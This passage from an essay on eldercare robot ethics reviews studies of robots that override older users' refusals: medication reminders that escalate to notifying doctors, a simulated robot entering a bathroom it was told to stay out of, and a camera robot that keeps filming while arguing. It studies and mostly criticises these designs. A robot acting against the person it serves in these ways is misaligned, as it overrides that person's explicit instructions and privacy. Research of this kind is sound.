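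The mechanism is plausible, but the focus groups could not show how large the effect is. Formal carers described clients who felt that, because they were paying, the carer should do things for them. This is evidence of an attitude, but nobody measured whether these clients became less able. *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty* (2025) also warns that relying too heavily on a robot may increase frailty. It recommends a robot that can vary how much initiative it takes, so that it might do more of the cooking when its user is unwell.

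It is unclear how much older people shared this worry. Bedaf and colleagues list independence among the topics that both kinds of carer discussed but older people did not. But elsewhere they say that every group discussed the tension between autonomy and independence.

Draper and Sorell also argue from fairness that it may be unjust to let one's abilities decline willingly, because taxpayers in a welfare state meet many of a dependent person's needs and relatives meet others. They say this applies at any age, as their own test requires. But younger adults who never exercise also create costs for others, and few people would accept a kitchen appliance that refused to work until they had been for a run. Marie may have a reason to walk, but it doesn't follow that her robot has the authority to make her.

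The choice is also less stark than it seems. Marie needs to move her leg, but walking to look at the garden would help her ulcers as much as walking to get a drink. The robot can bring the water and suggest a walk later, when her programme is over. Withholding the water would only use her thirst to pressure her into moving.

A robot can help someone keep an ability without refusing her anything. Draper and Sorell compare a robot that announces every dose of medicine, like an alarm clock, with one that speaks only after the person has missed a dose. The second robot gives her the chance to remember for herself and makes her less likely to take the tablets twice. But it must monitor whether she has taken them, which is far more intrusive when it involves a camera in the bathroom.

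### Can a robot persuade, and can it judge?

Participants accepted quite determined persuasion from human carers, as long as the older person could still reject it. They doubted that a robot could do the same. Informal carers predicted that their relatives would switch it off, and many people assumed that a human would have to explain the robot's suggestions.

Draper and Sorell think the doubt is justified because persuasion works through reasons. A robot that repeats a request without giving reasons, or that cannot respond to the person's reasons, may succeed only by wearing her down, which they regard as closer to coercion. The patience that some participants saw as an advantage makes this worse, because a machine never tires. So a robot should make few attempts, and someone should find out why the person keeps saying no.

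They also criticise a softer technique, in which the robot offers to join the person in the activity. This helps if she is afraid of tripping in the park and would like an arm to hold. But if she doesn't want to walk in the rain, offering to go with her misses the point and treats her refusal as childish stubbornness. For similar reasons, they would remove the sad face that appeared when someone ignored a suggestion, because it expressed a carer's disappointment rather than the user's own feelings. They would add an "ask me later" button, at least where the timing isn't medically important.

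Software can now hold a far better conversation than the Care-O-bot could in 2014. It can ask Marie why she doesn't want to walk and respond sensibly if she says her leg hurts. This weakens the claim that a robot can only repeat itself, but it makes another of the participants' worries more serious. A persuasive robot that is present all day and follows a plan other people wrote could influence her more than a nurse who visits once a week. Marie should at least know whose goal the robot is pursuing and be able to end the conversation.

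Judgement is harder. Bedaf and colleagues found that participants expected the robot to recognise circumstances, interpret them and decide as a human carer would. One older person objected that it wouldn't know whether Marie was having a bad day, had an upset stomach or was hungover. Formal carers who wanted a robot to override unsafe wishes were assuming it would have this understanding. If it doesn't, their argument for giving it discretion fails. Until a robot can read a situation as well as a good carer, it should carry out harmless requests, ask when uncertain, and call a person when the danger is serious.

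### What studies since 2020 have found

Later experiments with far larger samples support the preference for autonomy. Laakasuo, Palomäki and Kunnari (2023), in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, report a field study of 30 people and four experiments with 2,150 in total. Participants read about a doctor who orders a human or robot nurse to medicate a patient by force. They approved more of nurses who respected the patient's refusal than of those who obeyed the doctor, and they accepted forced medication more readily from a human than from a robot. The preference held regardless of how capable the robot seemed or whether the patient survived. ACCOMPANY's participants had also objected more to pressure from a machine than to similar pressure from a person.

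In this experiment the robot respects the patient by disobeying the doctor, so a general instruction to "obey" would not settle what it should do. Forcing medication on someone is also a much more violent way to override their wishes than refusing to fetch water, and people may reject it while tolerating milder overrides.

*Ethics 4.0* (2023) reports an experiment in which people saw an agent that respected a patient's autonomy as warmer but less capable and less trustworthy than one that decided for the patient's good. If relatives and care providers judge robots the same way, they may buy a robot that overrides refusals, even though they believe in principle that a refusal should stand.

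Design studies mostly support giving the user the final decision. Participants in *The Design of On-Body Robots for Older Adults* (2025) thought a therapist could influence what a wearable robot did, but the wearer had to keep ultimate control. Norman, aged 69, wanted it to stop at once when told to, and then ask whether to change the exercise or stop for the day. This is a better response to "no" than any in the ACCOMPANY scenarios, because the robot obeys first and then looks for the reason. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), people often wanted robotic furniture to ask before it moved or closed a drawer. They welcomed unprompted help when their hands were full or during routines such as taking medicine, but otherwise preferred to ask for it. Similarly, the earlier groups had accepted reminders more readily than attempts to change behaviour.

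The systematic review *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025) lists conflict with care providers over a robot's use among the hazards for older people. The evidence it quotes on this point comes from ACCOMPANY's own researchers, so the review is not independent confirmation.

The recent work is less conclusive about what a robot should do for someone who can't make the decision in question. In their nursing home study, Zhong and Schmiedel see this as part of the tension between autonomy and safety. All three kinds of ACCOMPANY group would have given less weight to such a person's wishes, but the researchers had not tried to recruit anyone in that position. Draper and Sorell argue that forcing people who lack capacity does not wrong them in the same way, because they have no autonomous choice to override. They add that force can still hurt and frighten them, and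 make them distrust the services that are supposed to help.

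## A person refuses medication: the Andersons' reminder robot

If Marie decided to stop taking her antibiotics, her robot could remind her again, accept her decision or tell her nurse. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, spent more than ten years developing programs to make this kind of choice. Their robot follows an ethical principle that a learning program derives from experts' judgements about particular cases.

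The Andersons took the idea of competing duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross. In his theory, a prima facie duty is one that a person should fulfil unless a stronger duty overrides it. People should keep their promises, for example, but may break a trivial one to prevent serious harm. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given situation, but the Andersons wanted a procedure that a machine could follow.

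### Learning a rule from four refusals

An early program, MedEthEx, advised health workers. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), Anderson, Anderson and Armen applied it to a single dilemma. An adult with decision-making capacity has refused a recommended treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

Each option gets a score for each of three duties: preventing harm, improving the patient's quality of life, and respecting autonomy. The first two scores run from −2 to +2. Trying again scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the health worker believes it is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A fully autonomous refusal must rest on a good enough understanding of the situation and be sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

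The researchers trained the program on four cases, taking the right answers from a book by two biomedical ethicists and from the views of their own project's ethicist. The scores below are for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order:

| Refusal | Try again | Accept | Judged right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would probably save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
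| A drug that would only ease some symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours about its safety | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | Accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | Try again | (2, 2, −2) |
| Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, apparently because of depression | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | Try again | (0, 4, −2) |

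The last column subtracts the rejected option's scores from the preferred option's. The learning program looks for minimum differences that reproduce all four judgements. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes how a later version does this. The program starts with a rule that accepts every comparison, including the four judgements reversed. It then raises the minimums until the rule rejects the reversed judgements. If the rule then also rejects a correct judgement, the program adds an alternative set of minimums to cover that case.

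Let H, B and A be the amounts by which one option beats the other on harm, benefit and autonomy. MedEthEx learned that the first option is preferable if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. A ≥ 3
2. H ≥ −1, B ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1
3. H ≥ 1 and A ≥ −2
4. B ≥ 3 and A ≥ −2

A health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would allow any harm or mean losing a large benefit. Otherwise, the worker should accept the refusal.

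Giving each duty a positive weight and adding up the weighted scores can't reproduce these judgements. If the weights are h, b and a, the chemotherapy case requires 2h + 2b > 2a, so h + b must be greater than a. The religious case requires 3a > 4h + 4b, so h + b must also be less than three quarters of a, which is impossible when a is positive.

The learned rule avoids this problem because it treats a fully autonomous refusal as decisive. Accepting such a refusal scores 3 points higher on autonomy than trying again, which meets the first condition however much harm follows. But if the health worker scores the religious man's refusal at 1 instead of 2, the advice changes to trying again. The advice in a life-and-death case therefore depends on how the health worker judges the man's reasons.

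### From advice to a robot that notifies

In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* (2010), the Andersons described programming a principle of this kind into Nao, a commercial humanoid robot that could walk to a patient, bring the medicine, talk, and email an overseer, typically a doctor. The overseer entered five things: when the medicine was due, the most harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm would take to develop, the most good the medicine could do, and how long it would take to lose that benefit. The robot used these to calculate how its duty scores changed over time.

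Under the new principle, a robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely damage the patient's welfare. This dropped MedEthEx's condition that the refusal be less than fully autonomous. The robot assumed that the patient was an adult with decision-making capacity. MedEthEx would therefore advise a doctor to accept the religious man's refusal, whereas Nao would report him.

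The Andersons could defend emailing the doctor by pointing out that an email doesn't force anyone to take medication, and that the doctor can still accept the refusal. That defense is reasonable for the first email. But if the doctor already knows the man's beliefs, the doctor learns nothing from a second email, and the man has to defend those beliefs again.

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, illustrate the Andersons' method with a patient who refuses a drug that would only make her more comfortable. They score notifying the overseer at (0, 1, −2) and not notifying at (0, −1, 2). The Andersons' answer is not to notify.

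Suppose that without the drug, she would also be in pain later. The rest of this example is illustrative. The drug is due at 10:00, and the doctor has entered considerable harm, scored as 2, developing over four hours. If harm grows steadily, its level after t hours is

harm = 2 × t/4, rounded down to a whole number

This level counts as a positive score for notifying and a negative score for waiting. The 2010 article states the principle only in words, but the thresholds from MedEthEx turn it into a rule the robot can calculate: notify if H ≥ 1 or B ≥ 3.

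| Time | Notify | Wait | Difference (notify minus wait) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | (0, 1, −2) | (0, −1, 2) | (0, 2, −4) | Wait |
| 11:00 | (0, 1, −2) | (0, −1, 2) | (0, 2, −4) | Wait |
| 12:00 | (1, 1, −2) | (−1, −1, 2) | (2, 2, −4) | Notify |
| 14:00 | (2, 1, −2) | (−2, −1, 2) | (4, 2, −4) | Notify |

The robot switches at noon, when the harm score reaches 1, however many times she has refused, because only the passing of time changes the numbers. Her autonomy score stays the same all morning, although calmly refusing for two hours is better evidence of a settled decision than waving the robot away once.

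The time of the switch also depends on small choices she would never see. Without the rounding, the robot would notify at 11:00. If the doctor had entered "some" harm, scored as 1, it would wait until 14:00.

In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) imagine EthEl, a future robot in an assisted living facility. EthEl tells a resident that it is time for a medicine meant to make him more comfortable. He is in the middle of a conversation and says he will take it later. The robot accepts, because little is at stake, and goes to fetch a book for someone else. By the time of the second reminder, a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine. When he ignores the robot, it explains why it can't accept another delay. He still doesn't agree to take the medicine, so the robot finds a nurse and tells her.

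EthEl handles the first postponement well because it doesn't treat "later" as "no". At the second reminder, though, the man is still busy talking and may not have been listening. Fetching the nurse makes sense because she can find out whether he was, but telling her that he "has not agreed" makes him sound more defiant than he may be.

### Choosing every action by the same principle

The Andersons later worked with Vincent Berenz, a robotics researcher at the Max Planck Institute, on a Nao robot that chose among six actions. Their paper, *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, lists these as charging its battery, reminding, engaging with the patient, warning, notifying an overseer and looking for a task. The robot detects conditions such as a low battery, a refused medicine, an ignored warning or a person who hasn't moved for a long time, and uses them to score each action on seven duties. It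 then ranks the actions using the learned principle and carries out the best one. When circumstances change, it scores and ranks them again.

Anderson and colleagues published the scores for one situation, in which reminding wins. Every action scores zero on preventing harm, avoiding a lack of interaction and preventing immobility. The other four duties separate the actions:

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for use | Do good | Respect autonomy |
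|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The principle ranks reminding above looking for a task because reminding keeps a commitment, even though looking for a task would do more good. The score is the same whether the commitment is to a doctor who ordered the reminder or to a resident who asked for it. For the resident, these two commitments are very different, since older people in the ACCOMPANY groups welcomed help with their own plans more than attempts to change them.

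A first reminder doesn't lower the autonomy score, a warning lowers it by 1, and notifying lowers it by 2. If warning and notifying are otherwise equal, the robot therefore has a reason to warn someone before reporting them. The warning gives the person a chance to take the medicine or explain the refusal before anyone else gets involved.

### How ethicists judged the rules

Anderson and Anderson tested their principles by asking five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They called this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge machine intelligence by comparing a machine's answers with a person's. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers (88 percent), and a majority agreed with it on every question.

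One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85 percent, which is still high. The bigger limitation is that 60 percent of the questions came from cases the program had trained on. Agreement on those shows that other ethicists share the original judgements, which the method depends on, but only the remaining 40 percent tested whether the rules extend to new cases.

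The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment, the dilemma that MedEthEx was built for. Anderson and Anderson respond that such decisions are ethically sensitive and that people are less likely to use a machine for them. They found much clearer agreement about medication reminders. But a resident who tells a reminder robot "no", rather than "later", has also refused treatment, and the robot must either accept the refusal or challenge it.

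The test involved no robot and no older people. It also left out much of the practical difficulty of working out, from a few words in a noisy dayroom, why someone has refused and how much harm will follow. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes using the approach in both a simulated and a real robot. This shows that the ranking can control a machine, but not whether residents would think it had treated them properly.

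### Can four cases be enough?

MedEthEx learned its rule from four cases and applied it to the other 14 cases possible under its scoring system. The Andersons argue that their learning method suits ethics because cases with agreed answers are scarce, and statistical methods need many more. Their rules are also easy to inspect, because someone can trace a robot's choice to the condition that produced it, and that condition to the case it came from. If a new case shows that a rule is wrong, the program can revise it.

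These are real advantages, but in all 18 cases, taking the treatment either prevents harm or makes no difference to it. This matters for older patients. Many people refuse a medicine because it makes them feel worse. Suppose a man refuses a drug after hearing exaggerated stories about it. The drug would greatly improve his life, but it would also make him unsteady and likely to fall. For illustration, trying again might score (−1, 2, −1) and accepting his refusal (1, −2, 1).

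Trying again minus accepting then gives (−2, 4, −2), which meets the fourth condition, and accepting minus trying again gives (2, −4, 2), which meets the third. The rule ranks each option above the other, so it gives no usable advice. The Andersons never trained the program on such a case. Adding one would force it to tighten the rule's conditions, but someone would have to notice the gap first. A robot that ran into the gap during a morning round would need a safe default, such as asking the man what bothers him about the drug.

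### Whose judgement goes into the numbers?

Hooker and Kim object to building the principle on intuition at all. They cite evidence that irrelevant details of a situation sway moral intuitions, and that professional ethicists' intuitions do not differ significantly from other people's. The Andersons reply that long reflection on ethics does produce expertise. They also think that people will agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other, and that machines should make no decisions where ethicists disagree.

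The last reply doesn't work well for a robot that has already heard a refusal. As Hooker and Kim point out, not choosing is also a choice. If the robot does nothing, it has accepted the refusal, and if it passes the question to a nurse, it has told her about the refusal. The Andersons' restriction makes more sense as advice about which jobs to give a robot. A care home could let a robot remind people about vitamins, but have a nurse bring the medicines that residents often have serious reasons to refuse.

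Hooker and Kim also argue that the scores can't protect autonomy when many people stand to gain. They imagine a company that gets an innocent manager jailed to please its shareholders. If 10,000 shareholders each gain a little, they say, the violation of her autonomy would have to score −10,001 to outweigh the total benefit. This objection doesn't apply to MedEthEx, which doesn't add up its scores. Under its conditions, no benefit, however large, can justify a loss of more than 2 on autonomy unless the option also does better on another duty, and even then the loss of autonomy is limited. The objection is stronger against the reminder robot, whose principle as stated in 2010 has no such limit.

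Their own theory defines a violation of autonomy as interference with another person's plan of action, where a plan includes the person's reasons. Interference is not a violation if the person has given informed consent to it under certain conditions. For example, a woman might agree in advance that the robot should tell her daughter if she misses two heart tablets in a row, and the robot would be carrying out her plan by doing so. But the theory also implies that interfering with behaviour that has no coherent rationale doesn't violate autonomy, which is a harsh result for a man with dementia who dislikes a tablet and can't say why.

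Even a perfect principle would depend on the scores it receives. In Anderson and Anderson's view, the principle captures how duties relate, while another part of the system must work out the scores for a particular moment and how probable they are. This separation is sensible engineering, but inspecting the principle won't reveal a doctor's careless entry. In the worked example, the noon switch moved by two hours because of one word on a form.

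The patient has the smallest role. Ethicists judge the cases, programmers build the scoring, and the overseer enters the harm and benefit. None of the five entries records how much the patient minds the drug or whom she would want told about a refusal. In a passage that Hooker and Kim quote, the Andersons wrote that ordinary people are "not likely to be the best judges" of ethical dilemmas. Even if that is true of weighing duties, the patient is usually the best judge of how bad her pain is and what the tablets do to her, so the scores should include those facts. The robot could ask her at the start how much discomfort she would accept before it told anyone, and show her what it had recorded.

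### Newer approaches

Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed concerns about robots in healthcare, education and private homes, had two focus groups of technology ethicists check the resulting list of values, and built it into a web tool called the HRI Value Compass. A designer could use the list to spot a duty that the Andersons' seven leave out, such as privacy. But the list came from literature and experts, so residents still have no say in which duties are included.

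Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* discusses robots for people with mild cognitive impairment, which affects nearly 22 percent of Americans aged 65 and over. It proposes the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which considers the intentions behind an action, the action itself and its results. The model would be written in deontic logic, a formal language for what is required, permitted or forbidden. The model could distinguish between actions that have the same outcome. Hiding a tablet in someone's yoghurt and persuading him to take it both get the medicine into him, but only hiding it deceives him. Other researchers write a robot's rules by hand and let it make exceptions.

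Commercial products already remind users and notify caregivers, even though there is no agreed principle for doing so. Berlinger et al. (2026) describe ElliQ, a companion robot built on large language models, which keeps track of medicines and can notify a caregiver if its user feels unwell.

A language model might ask a man why he was refusing and use his answer to supply the missing autonomy score to a rule like MedEthEx's, so that a settled religious objection counted for more than an objection based on a false rumour. But a one-point change in that score was enough to reverse the advice. If the model mistook an unusual conviction for confusion, it would press a man who had made up his mind, while the opposite mistake would leave him without a medicine he needed.

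## The locked-out robot: privacy and danger in the bathroom

When someone goes into the bathroom and doesn't come out, a robot waiting outside has little to go on except the time. The person may be unable to say anything, whereas someone who refuses a medicine can usually say why. Ramanayake and Nallur simulated the bathroom situation in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (2023), using three robots that made decisions in different ways.

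In one scenario, a robot monitors an older woman who lives alone. Its main job is to follow her around the house and record her daily activities, because the recordings could reveal cognitive problems. It can also recognise an emergency, but only if it can see her. She tells it not to follow her into the bathroom. Her bathroom visits last 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and this time she is still inside after 15. The robot can stay outside, go in, or leave to charge its battery.

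### How the three robots decide

The rule-following and rule-bending robots work from the same three rules:

1. If the resident has told the robot not to follow her into a room, it must stay out until she tells it to continue following her.
2. If she tells it to move away, it must move away.
3. It must not go to the charging station while its battery is above 25 percent.

The rule-following robot does whatever these rules allow and nothing else.

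The utility-adding robot ignores the rules and scores each action on autonomy, wellbeing and availability. An action scores 1 on autonomy if it obeys the resident's instruction, 0 if she has given none, −0.7 if it disobeys her and −1 if it physically restrains her. Going to where the robot last saw her always scores 0.7 on wellbeing, while the score for staying outside falls over time. Availability depends mainly on the battery. The robot adds up the scores, weighting autonomy and wellbeing equally, and prefers the action with the highest total.

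The rule-bending robot has an ethical governor, a software layer that checks possible actions before the robot carries one out. The governor starts from the rules but can set one aside. It stores earlier situations, each with an expert opinion on whether a certain action was acceptable and what the intention behind it was. In a new situation, it takes a vote among the three most similar cases, giving closer matches more weight. For example, cases at distances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 would get 4, 2 and 1 votes. If the expert opinion in the closest case supported going in and the opinions in the other two supported staying out, going in would win by 4 to 3.

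The governor also has a "character", which gives each value a weight from 1 to 10. Ramanayake and Nallur set wellbeing to 9, and autonomy and availability to 3 each. In *A Virtuous Care-Robot?*, a set of slides about their work, they explain that a higher weight lowers the score an action must reach on that value before the robot may break a rule. The robot breaks a rule only if the expert opinion and its character both support doing so.

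They took the idea from research on people who deliberately break rules to help others. But a nurse who lets a husband stay after visiting hours breaks the hospital's rule for the patient's sake, whereas this robot would break the patient's own rule. It would also go back to following her, which is what she had objected to.

### Five visits to the bathroom

Each step in the simulation lasts 30 seconds, and the count starts while the woman is still on her way to the bathroom.

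| Case | Rule-following robot | Utility-adding robot | Rule-bending robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Normal visit of 10 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| 2. She never comes out | Stays out | Goes in at step 271 | Goes in at step 43 |
| 3. She takes 20 minutes but is fine | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in at step 43 |
| 4. Normal visit, battery at 8 percent | Charges at step 26 | Charges at step 1, returns at step 9, charges at step 36, returns at step 44 | Charges at step 26, returns at step 47 |
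| 5. Normal visit, three past emergencies | Stays out | Goes in at step 82 | Goes in at step 23 |

Ramanayake and Nallur say that in case 2 the rule-bending robot went in once the woman had been in the bathroom for about 30 steps, the average visit time plus one standard deviation. She must have entered, then, at around step 13. On this estimate, the rule-bending robot waited about 15 minutes and the utility-adding robot more than two hours. The rule-following robot would have waited until its battery ran low.

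In case 4, the utility-adding robot left to charge before the woman reached the bathroom. The rule-bending robot's stored cases favoured charging from step 13, but its governor rejected this and kept the robot near her for longer. Ramanayake and Nallur count this as a success. It is a modest one, because if she came out on time, she had been gone for about seven minutes when the robot went to look for her where it had last seen her.

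### Why the utility-adding robot waits so long

For a healthy resident with no past emergencies, the wellbeing score for staying outside is

W = 2 / (1 + e^(0.0596 × (T − 30))) − 1

T is the number of steps since the robot last saw her. W falls from about 0.29 after 10 minutes (T = 20) to about −0.71 after 30 minutes (T = 60). Staying outside also scores 1 for autonomy, because it obeys her instruction. Going in scores −0.7 for autonomy and 0.7 for wellbeing, which cancel out. The battery level affects both actions equally, so it doesn't change the choice.

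| Time since she went in | Stay outside (1 + W) | Go in (−0.7 + 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.29 | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 0.29 | 0 |
| 60 minutes | 0.01 | 0 |

W approaches −1 but never reaches it, so under the published formulas the robot should never go in. By step 271, however, staying outside leads by less than three millionths of a point. The computer probably rounded this to a tie, and the robot breaks ties in favor of following the resident. The lead is about as small at step 82 in case 5, which supports this explanation. If this explanation is right, the robot went in mainly because of a rounding error, not out of concern for the resident's safety.

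This result doesn't show that adding up scores is a bad method, because the rule-bending robot's character put wellbeing far above autonomy, while the utility-adding robot weighted them equally. If the utility-adding robot had multiplied wellbeing by 9 and autonomy by 3, going in would have scored 4.2 and staying outside 3 + 9W. It would then have gone in after about 13 minutes, slightly sooner than the rule-bending robot.

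The wellbeing formula has other odd effects. Past emergencies make the score fall faster after 15 minutes, but they also raise it before then. Five minutes into a visit, a woman with three past emergencies scores 0.999, and a woman with none scores only 0.53. The formula also includes a health score from 0 to 1, which is normally 1. If 1 means good health, the robot would become concerned more slowly about a sick woman than a healthy one, and at 0 the length of her visit would make no difference. Ramanayake and Nallur say they created the formulas for the simulator and a real robot would need more accurate ones.

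### How often would the robot walk in on her?

In case 3, the woman was fine and would have come out about five minutes later. Ramanayake and Nallur accept that the rule-bending robot violated her autonomy for no benefit, and that the other two robots did better. They blame the robot's inability to see behind the wall.

They regard case 5 as a success because the robot took her history into account. But she had been inside for only about five minutes, half her average visit, and the case describes a normal 10-minute visit. She would have had a robot come in on her while nothing was wrong. (The published timings are hard to reconcile, since the utility-adding robot supposedly went in at step 82, long after such a visit should have ended.)

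False alarms would be frequent. If the lengths of her visits are normally distributed, about 16 percent of them last longer than the average plus one standard deviation. If she uses the bathroom six times a day, the robot would come in about once a day. If it waited 20 minutes instead of 15, only 2.3 percent of visits would trigger it, or about one a week. Five more minutes on the floor could matter after a stroke or a heavy bleed, but if the robot intrudes every day, she may switch it off, and then it couldn't help her in an emergency.

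### Asking through the door

A human carer would knock and ask if she was all right. The simulated robot could not do this or call anyone. It also accepted commands only from someone it could see, so the woman could not have told it through the bathroom door to come in if she had fallen, or to go away if she was just taking a long bath.

Letting the robot speak would remove much of the dilemma. Asking "Do you need help?" after 15 minutes would interrupt about one visit in six, but that is a much smaller intrusion than a camera coming through the door. As with Louis after a fall, the robot would have reason to wait if she answered clearly and to call someone if she stayed silent. Before calling, it should ask again more loudly, since she might have the tap running or not be wearing her hearing aids.

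Ramanayake and Nallur had described a fuller version of the scenario a year earlier, in *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots* (2022). In that version, the robot might go in to check after an unusually long wait and then alert a care worker. In a related scenario, about a robot waiting outside another resident's bedroom, they point out that a needless alert can take a care worker away from somebody who needs help more. The best time to call also depends on how long help would take to arrive, so the robot may need to call sooner for a woman living alone whose daughter is 40 minutes away than it would in a care home.

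Liedo (2024) argues in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users* that home robots should never act paternalistically towards older people who can make their own decisions. Taken strictly, this would seem to bar a robot from entering the bathroom after being told not to. But "don't follow me" normally means that she wants privacy while she washes or uses the toilet, and is unlikely to mean that she wants to be left on the floor if she passes out. The robot is arguably doing what she would want if it calls for help when she doesn't answer, but it is plainly overriding her if it goes in while she is telling it to stay out.

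The robot could avoid much of this guesswork by asking her, on a day when nothing is wrong, how long it should wait, what it should say through the door and whom it should call. She might also prefer to have a neighbour with a key check on her rather than a robot with a camera.

### Who chose nine for wellbeing?

Ramanayake and Nallur let whoever has the authority to set up the robot choose the weights. That could be the resident, but it could also be a care company that fears being sued or a son who lives abroad. A weight of 9 for wellbeing looks harmless on a settings page, and the resident would understand it better if it came with a note that the robot might come into the bathroom every day.

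According to their slides, changing the weights produced very different behaviour, so the choice of weights is important. The slides also describe later tests in which two ethicists gave mostly favourable ratings to a medication robot that used the same method. In other tests, care workers and older adults watched or used robots that a hidden person controlled, and on average their trust rose significantly more for the robots that bent rules. These results are encouraging, but people who trust a robot in a demonstration may not accept it at the bathroom door.

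The stored judgements need as much scrutiny as the weights. One experienced elder-care practitioner checked them, which was reasonable for a first simulation, and someone can look up which cases led to a decision and correct them. But the cases reflect one professional's view of when to override a resident's privacy, and professionals disagree about this.

### Medical staff and caregivers disagree about filming

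Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, asked 25 nurses and other medical workers and 22 care workers in South Korea about a similar case. Mr. A has nearly fallen twice recently, so he leaves the bathroom door open for the robot to monitor him. He doesn't want it to watch him undress. The participants answered on scales from 1 to 7:

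| Question | Care workers | Medical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Should the robot stop filming immediately if he asks? (7 = stop immediately) | 3.82 | 5.28 |
| Is the robot's observation an injury to dignity or part of treatment? (7 = treatment) | 6.05 | 4.88 |
| Does privacy or fall detection matter more? (7 = fall detection) | 6.41 | 5.48 |
| Does telling the family about his bowel movements and health invade his privacy? (7 = no) | 5.82 | 4.72 |

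All four differences were statistically significant. Kim and colleagues suggest that care workers see observation as part of their job, like giving medicine or keeping records. The care workers did not simply reject Mr. A's request, though. Their average of 3.82 is close to the middle of the scale, and their answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. (The paper's table lists larger figures as standard deviations, but its own test results show that these are variances.)

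The study did not consult any older people. Kim and colleagues assumed that an older person's goals would be the same as the family's, and set aside shared decision-making. Mr. A's case is about a difference between those goals, since he has agreed to monitoring but wants to limit it.

The team then built Dori, a teddy bear on a wheeled base with a camera. They based its ethical settings on the care workers' answers because it would take over part of their role. If someone says "Turn off the camera", Dori explains why the monitoring is necessary and asks again. It switches the camera off after a second "no". During some care tasks it may ask up to three times. Similarly, if someone refuses medicine, Dori stops after three prompts and sends a record to the family and medical staff. Both groups had opposed stopping at the first refusal of medicine.

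Asking again may be sensible when someone refuses a tablet, but it is a poor response to a man who is about to undress, because the camera keeps running while Dori explains itself. Dori would do better to turn the camera off first and discuss it afterwards.

Dori's sensing method is more promising. Software finds 33 points on the body in each camera image, and Dori uses 17 of them, including the shoulders, hips and knees. If any joint suddenly moves away from its average position over the previous four images, the robot calculates the person's posture in three dimensions. In one test, a hip angle that swung from 0 to −70 degrees indicated a fall. Dori can then record that a fall happened without storing any pictures.

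This protects people against leaked or misused images, but the camera is still in the room, and a man who is undressing can't see whether it is saving pictures or only joint positions. The positions could also reveal how long he sits on the toilet and how often he gets up at night. Kim and colleagues had not yet tested Dori in older people's homes.

### Robots that report on residents and on carers

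Even if the robot takes no pictures, someone receives the information it records. In *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, Jenkins and Draper (2015) examined who that should be, using the same ACCOMPANY focus groups that discussed Louis and his fall alerts. The older participants were the most willing to have the robot monitor health and pass information to professionals, which surprised Jenkins and Draper because older people's privacy was at stake. Not all of the older participants agreed, and one called such monitoring unethical.

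Some professional carers realised that the robot could watch them too. One Dutch carer feared that "it can be programmed at all times to turn against me". Jenkins and Draper think it is legitimate to use a robot to protect older people from neglect or abuse by professionals or relatives. They add that a resident who knows the robot is checking on her carer may begin to distrust a good one. Monitoring is particularly awkward during bathing, because a recording that could reveal rough handling would also show the resident naked, and the carer may be the person who normally decides when to turn the robot off.

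Confidentiality suggests that a robot should report only to the professional care team, not to relatives. But a daughter who has always kept track of her mother's health may find that the robot now collects the same information and doesn't share it with her. Jenkins and Draper worry that she will feel she ranks below a machine and do less for her mother, who would then have less company as well as less care. The participants' views about who counts as family also complicate the choice of whom to alert. Several thought that Louis's sons should make decisions about him, although his daughters-in-law did much of the caring. A robot that alerted only the sons might not reach the people most likely to come.

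Jenkins and Draper recommend agreeing the terms in advance. The older person would decide what happens to the information, could choose to be present when carers look at it, and could revise the arrangement at intervals. They also warn that if the robot is easy to customise, a domineering relative could take control of the settings. One solution would be to let relatives request more monitoring but require the older person to approve it. Someone independent would help if she no longer has the capacity to decide.

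They conclude that carers may sometimes limit autonomy in the short term to protect it in the long term. This argument has some force in the bathroom, since a woman who lies injured for hours may lose the ability to live at home. But it could also justify almost any intrusion on someone who is frail. Its strength depends on how likely the harm is and how well the robot can detect it. A robot that went in every day to prevent a rare disaster would take away much of her privacy.

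### Can a sensor tell that someone has fallen?

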